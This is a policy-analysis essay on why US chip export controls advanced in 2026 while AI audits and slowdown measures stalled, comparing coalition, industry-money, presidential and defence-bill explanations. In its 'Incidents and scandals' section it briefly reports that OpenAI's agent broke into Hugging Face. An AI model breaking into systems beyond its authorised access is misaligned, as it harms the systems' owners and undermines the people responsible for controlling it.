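A country may also hold back because racing invites an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) develops this idea into a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from the fear that a state with far superior AI could dominate every other state, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop it.

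States could respond to a rival's all-out bid for AI dominance with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs, then bomb its data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make such a bid, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage it. The proposal combines this deterrence with tight control of chips and model weights, and with stronger domestic chip production, both of which hawks already want.

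The theory suits hawks because it doesn't depend on trusting Chinese promises. But it would deter only a bid for dominance, not ordinary competition, which includes most of the progress that worries safety advocates. It also requires each side to see what the other is doing and roughly agree on what counts as too much. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but a model that has begun to improve itself quickly may look like any other software until it is too late to sabotage it. An attack on a data centre could also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

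Deterrence also complicates the plan to use a lead for caution. A two-year lead would leave time for many delays, but it would also give China more reason to fear American dominance and attack first. Washington could reduce that fear by showing Beijing that it was using the time for safety, which again requires some form of verification.

Brakel argued in 2024 that China and Russia would probably take pre-emptive military action if America seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. "Probably" seems too strong. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, although it could not have been sure how long the monopoly would last. But the risk counts against racing even if an attack is unlikely, and hawks usually leave it out when they list the benefits of a lead.

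Bessent is the best example of an official who takes a hard line on chips and also supports talks. He pressed for the incident channel in September, then argued for tougher action on diverted chips in November. The two positions are compatible because the channel doesn't reduce America's lead. Prominent hawks who have endorsed even a short waiting period are much harder to find.

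## Does the coalition explain the pattern?

Most hawks support chip controls and few support a waiting period, which suggests that they will join safety advocates on anything that leaves America's lead alone. The full argument that the alliance favours export controls and state power has five steps:

1. A coalition of hawks and advocates can pass only what both accept.
2. Both accept chip controls and a more capable state.
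3. Both accept tests for cyberattacks and weapons, but many hawks are lukewarm about tests for loss of control.
4. Hawks reject slowdown.
5. Chip controls and state capability therefore survive, evaluations survive in part, and slowdown does not.

The first four steps don't establish the conclusion, because a measure that both camps accept can still fail if Nvidia or the president opposes it. The first step is also nearly true by definition, since a coalition here means groups that support the same measure. A testable claim is that support from both camps gets a measure further than support from only one.

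*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) provides good evidence that the two camps' views overlap on chips. Tim Scott described a global AI race that America has to win. Elizabeth Warren promised to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but added that whatever people think of AI regulation, she had not met one American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Scott and Warren disagree about how fast America should go, but both want to stop the chips from reaching China.

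### The outcomes side by side

The stages in the table are introduction (1), committee (2), passage by one chamber (3), enactment or a binding order (4), funding (5) and enforcement (6). A zero means nobody had formally introduced the text. "Unclear" means the camp's main groups took no clear public position.

| Type | Measure | Stage reached | Hawks | Advocates | Main opponent | Lost on the way |
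|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | GAIN AI Act | 3 | Yes | Yes | Nvidia, White House | The whole measure |
| Chip controls | OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | 2, with a place agreed in the defence bill | Yes | Yes | Nvidia | Firm location checks; part of the Blackwell ban's length |
| Chip controls | Remote-access rule | 4 | Yes | Yes | Commerce Department leaders | A dormant control on model weights |
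| State capability | Pentagon provisions in the 2026 defence act | 4 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| State capability | Statute and larger budget for CAISI | 0 | Some | Yes | White House | CAISI's freedom to publish |
| State capability | NSA testing order | 4 | Unclear | Wanted more | Technology executives | Compulsion; open-weight models |
| Power to stop a model | Fable 5 order | 6, then withdrawn | Some | In part | Anthropic | Everything except Anthropic's promises |
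| Power to stop a model | AI Kill Switch Act | 1 | One sponsor | Yes | Unclear | Nothing yet |
| Evaluations | Hawley–Blumenthal bill and FRONTIER Act | 1 | A few | Yes | Trump, House leaders | FRONTIER's Republican sponsors |
| Transparency | California, New York and Illinois laws | 4 | No role | Yes | Technology trade groups | Bans on dangerous releases; most audits |
| Slowdown | Waiting period or cap | 0 | No | Many | Trump | Anything binding |

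In Congress, bills with joint backing have advanced further than others. The chip bills passed the Senate or were included in the agreed defence bill, while the bills that mainly advocates supported got no further than introduction. Joint backing was not enough, however, for the GAIN AI Act or for sanctions on distillation. Members of both camps asked for those sanctions in June, and American developers would have gained from them, but none of the three chip bills includes them.

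Safety advocates may not have made much difference on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2. Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who introduced the Chip Security Act with a Republican, said it had cleared committee unanimously, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). With these margins, both bills would probably have cleared committee without the advocates' help. The advocates may have mattered earlier, when members were drafting the bills and looking for co-sponsors, but we can't tell that from the votes.

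State capability fits the argument worst. Ted Budd and Ro Khanna defended CAISI partly because of its work on Chinese models, and safety advocates valued it too. If support from both groups were enough to save a measure, CAISI should have been one of the easiest to protect. It ended the year with no statute and a tenth of the money the June draft would have authorised.

The state laws are also a problem for the argument, because they passed without the hawks. IAPP reports that Governor Newsom has since signed two more in California: SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. These laws suggest that advocates need hawks mainly where they need Republican votes. If so, advocates might do just as well in Washington with populists such as Josh Hawley.

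The table has eleven rows but far fewer independent cases. Nearly all the federal rows involve the same president and the same Congress, and three of the chip bills are part of one package. No row contains a measure that hawks wanted and advocates opposed, so the table cannot show whether hawks need the advocates. Advocates also choose their proposals with hawks in mind, so the table is missing the measures they never drafted. If Trump signs the defence bill, three of the bills will move from stage 2 to stage 4 at once.

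### Industry opposition and election money

Perhaps the companies that would pay for a measure determine whether it survives. This explanation's predictions differ most clearly from the coalition theory's on chips. Nvidia has enormous sums at stake, so chip controls should fail even if both camps support them. Audits should pass once the developers stop resisting.

The defeat of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 fits this explanation well, but the next year's events fit it badly. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report in which a former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia called the company the biggest opponent of the OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. A trade group that includes Nvidia also opposed the measures, but congressional leaders agreed to include them anyway. OpenAI was emailing congressional offices to ask for safety legislation, yet no audit law followed. OpenAI and Anthropic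 may want a weaker law than their public statements suggest, as Anthropic's October draft was, but Congress did not pass a weak law either.

Election spending is a separate source of influence. Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, put $250 million of crypto and AI money into the 2026 midterms. By the morning after the election, twelve of the competitive races they had entered had been decided, and their side had lost nine, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Of the $103 million they spent on those twelve races, $74.7 million went to the losing side. Their side won every race that was already safe for it (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

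White's totals combine two industries, so they do not measure what AI companies achieved alone. The AI groups' biggest general-election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival group that favours regulation, called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against rules.

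Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres, but those voters were not necessarily thinking about frontier models. Someone who dislikes a noisy data centre that pushes up electricity bills may have no opinion about losing control of AI.

The money could also have worked before anyone voted, by making members nervous about AI bills. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, kept the House away from the subject until after the election. If fear of the super PACs explains that, Republicans should have become bolder in November. Stronger bills did appear, but the revised FRONTIER Act had no Republican sponsor. A few weeks is a short time to judge by, though, and the super PACs may return with better tactics. The groups had already begun changing tactics in October because of a backlash in both parties, according to *AI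 Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026).

Lobbying may be a better investment than elections. According to Jim Banks, Nvidia spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act, about a fifteenth of what the super PACs spent on the losing side of those twelve races. Nvidia also had the White House's support, which a super PAC can't buy for a candidate.

### A race against a growing industry

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) gives one reason companies might become harder to regulate each year. Officials learn about a new technology's harms mainly by watching people use it. Meanwhile, the industry grows and turns some of its wealth into political power. By the time officials know which rule they want, the companies may be strong enough to stop it.

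Callander, an economist at Stanford's business school, lists four sources of that power: the number of voters who work in the industry or its supply chain, public sympathy, money, and where those voters live. He follows the economist Mancur Olson in arguing that organised groups predict political outcomes better than opinion polls do. This would explain why voters may not get compulsory testing even when most of them tell pollsters they want it.

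In the coalition theory, a measure's chances depend on its type rather than on timing, as in Callander's argument. If Callander is right, a measure that fails this year should be less likely to succeed next year. But chip controls failed in 2025 and came much closer to succeeding in 2026, even though the AI industry was larger by then.

His list of sources of power fits the record better than his deadline does. Nvidia kept its money but lost public sympathy after news reports of Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. ASML has much revenue at stake in the MATCH Act, but most of its workforce is outside the United States, so it can deliver few votes to members of Congress. The wider industry also lost sympathy because of anger over data centres.

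Callander also suggests keeping the industry politically divided, so that companies lobby against each other and reveal what they know. The industry is already divided over chips, because American developers gain when their Chinese rivals have fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audit law that Illinois passed, while a trade group opposed it. But a split does not guarantee success. The heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September, and Trump still rejected it.

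The chapter is a short theoretical argument with no data of its own, so these comparisons are only a rough test. Callander recommends that Congress give an agency clear authority early, because Senate rules that require more than a simple majority make it hard for an industry to take that authority away later. Congress never gave CAISI such authority, so the White House could silence it without a vote.

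### The president's preferences

If Trump's wishes decide the outcome, federal measures should take effect when he wants them, regardless of who else supports them. This fits 2026 well. The remote-access rule, the NSA order and the Fable 5 order all came from his administration, and he rejected a slowdown that the leading laboratories had endorsed.

The government's secrecy about its testing programme also fits. In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the voluntary framework, in a letter led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology. IAPP reports that another group, Protect Democracy, sued for its release. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

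The chip bills are the best case for separating this explanation from the coalition theory. Trump openly supported Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Reuters in November that the hurdle for the bills was "getting the White House onboard". The White House had helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act, so this explanation predicts that negotiators would drop the chip bills again, but in December they agreed to include them. The Senate Banking Committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

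But Trump's preferences are hard to determine. He allowed sales of the H200 chip and also approved action against diverted chips three times. An explanation based on his preferences can fit either decision after the fact, so it predicts little. It is more useful for slowdown and for CAISI, where the White House's position was consistent.

### The defence bill

Export controls may have done well simply because they belong in a defence bill. On this view, a measure's subject matters more than its supporters. A rule about chips for China fits easily into the NDAA, while a yearly audit of a software company fits less easily and has to pass Congress as a separate bill.

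Under the coalition theory, improving testing at the Pentagon and improving it at CAISI are much the same kind of state-capability measure. The Pentagon's provisions became law in the 2026 defence act, while the CAISI proposal was in a draft about AI developers and did not advance. This difference favours the defence-bill explanation, though the Pentagon's provisions were also more modest and were not tied to a fight over state laws.

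A place in the defence bill is hard to win, however. The GAIN AI Act and the preemption of state laws both had powerful supporters in 2025, and negotiators left both out. Somebody has to persuade congressional leaders to accept a measure before the defence bill can carry it. The audit bills took another route, and nobody knows how one would fare if a sponsor rewrote it as a condition for selling AI to the Pentagon.

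If Trump signs the chip bills, his signature will not be evidence of how much the alliance mattered, because he would be accepting them along with the entire defence budget. Although it would be unwise for the sponsors to ask for a separate vote on the OVERWATCH Act, that vote would be much better evidence.

### Incidents and scandals

Shocks best explain the timing. The news about Huang broke in early November. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access within days, and Scott endorsed the chip bills the next month. The bills were already in the Senate's defence package, and the scandal made them harder to remove. MacKenzie thought the revelations had made siding with Nvidia more damaging for Trump's team, according to The Straits Times.

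Shocks alone don't explain the outcome, because 2026 had many of them and evaluations still didn't advance as fast. In July, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Semafor's sources, cited by IAPP, said his resignation was the main reason for the talks between Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a safety bill. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a Senate investigation. None of this had produced a binding federal audit by early December.

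This contrast is the best evidence for the coalition theory. Chip controls and audits each had a scandal, and both had bills ready when it came. Hawley had introduced his ten months before the Hugging Face breach. But the main hawks had spent the year fighting for chip controls and had done little for audits, so they were ready to use the scandal that helped the case for chip controls but not the one that helped the case for audits.

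Another possible reason is that BIS already had the legal power to restrict chip exports, so it could write a rule in days, while no agency had a comparable power to order audits. The Fable 5 order supports this, because officials acted against an American model within three days once they decided export law would let them. After a shock, the government may tend to use the powers it already has, in which case whether a power exists in law matters more than who supported it. That would be a reason for safety advocates to accept a weak audit law now and wait for the next accident.

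### Beliefs that people will and will not trade

In 1988 the political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed the advocacy coalition framework, which he later developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith. It divides political beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how much liberty to give up for security. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, such as the belief that the government should restrain American AI developers. Secondary beliefs are about details such as deadlines and budgets.

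In this framework, a coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and work together over years. Hawks and safety advocates are therefore two coalitions that sometimes want the same thing. They agree that China should have fewer chips but disagree about whether American laboratories need restraining, and success on chips doesn't resolve that disagreement. The theory also allows for a more optimistic outcome, because allies who win together on chips could come to trust each other and then trade favours on audits.

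The framework also predicts that people will give up secondary details long before they give up a policy core belief. The chip negotiators did this when they shortened the Blackwell ban and loosened the location checks but still restricted sales to China. Safety groups refused to trade away state laws even for compulsory federal audits, which suggests that the states' freedom to regulate had become close to a core belief for them.

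Sabatier thought that core beliefs change slowly, usually over a decade or more, and that large policy changes often need an outside shock. Hawks may come to favour audits through a slow change in beliefs, but the record since 2024 is too short to show it. Hawley's support for compulsory tests need not be an example, because he had distrusted technology companies for years and could support the tests without changing his mind. Researchers using the framework must also identify people's beliefs, and public statements in this field are a poor guide to them.

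### Scoring the texts

The bills might show whether the alliance changes their content. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies from 0 to 100 on five subjects, including national security and safety. The scores measure how strongly a text focuses on each subject, not the quality of the policy.

Each subject has a weighted checklist. Testing requirements make up 25% of the safety score, incident reporting 15% and outside audits 10%. Export controls make up 15% of the national-security score. The tool cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words, then uses a language model to turn each passage and each checklist item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these lists and gives each item the score of the passage that matches it best. A long bill with a single paragraph on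 foreign hackers can therefore score high on the item that paragraph matches.

The researchers chose 91 documents with the help of 24 experts, most of them based in the United States, and later tried the tool on 883 American policy documents from a Georgetown University database. Of the 91, 73 scored highest on the subject the researchers had assigned them, and most of the exceptions were safety documents. The 20 safety documents scored slightly higher on average on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). A US defence authorisation act scored 60.2 on national security and 52.7 on safety, while the European Union's AI Act scored 52.9 on national security and 61.4 on safety.

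These results support the idea that both camps can find something to like in the same text, but less strongly than they appear to. Both checklists give points for language on cybersecurity, so some of the overlap comes from the tool itself. There is no separate item for loss of control, so the scores cannot separate the tests that hawks readily accept from the ones they are unsure about. The scoring also doesn't distinguish between imposing something and forbidding it, so a bill that abolished export controls could score as high as one that created them.

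Carvão and colleagues did not study which policies passed, but somebody could use their tool to do so. If the alliance reshapes bills to suit hawks, national-security scores should rise and testing scores should fall between the first draft and the final law. Bills folded into the NDAA might show the same change because the NDAA is a defense bill, so a fair study would compare them with standalone bills. People would still have to read each text to see what happened to the provisions on loss of control.

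The next Congress will offer another comparison, because Democrats will control it from January 2027 while Trump remains president and most of the leading hawks keep their seats. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia could face more scrutiny by new Congress*, expects the new majority to press Nvidia harder, but nearly every explanation would predict that. The fate of an audit bill will be more informative. If one passes the Senate only after hawks such as Banks support it, the coalition theory will look much stronger. If it passes with populist Republicans and no hawks, advocates will have been seeking the wrong allies. If both groups support it and Trump vetoes it, the president's preferences will have mattered most.
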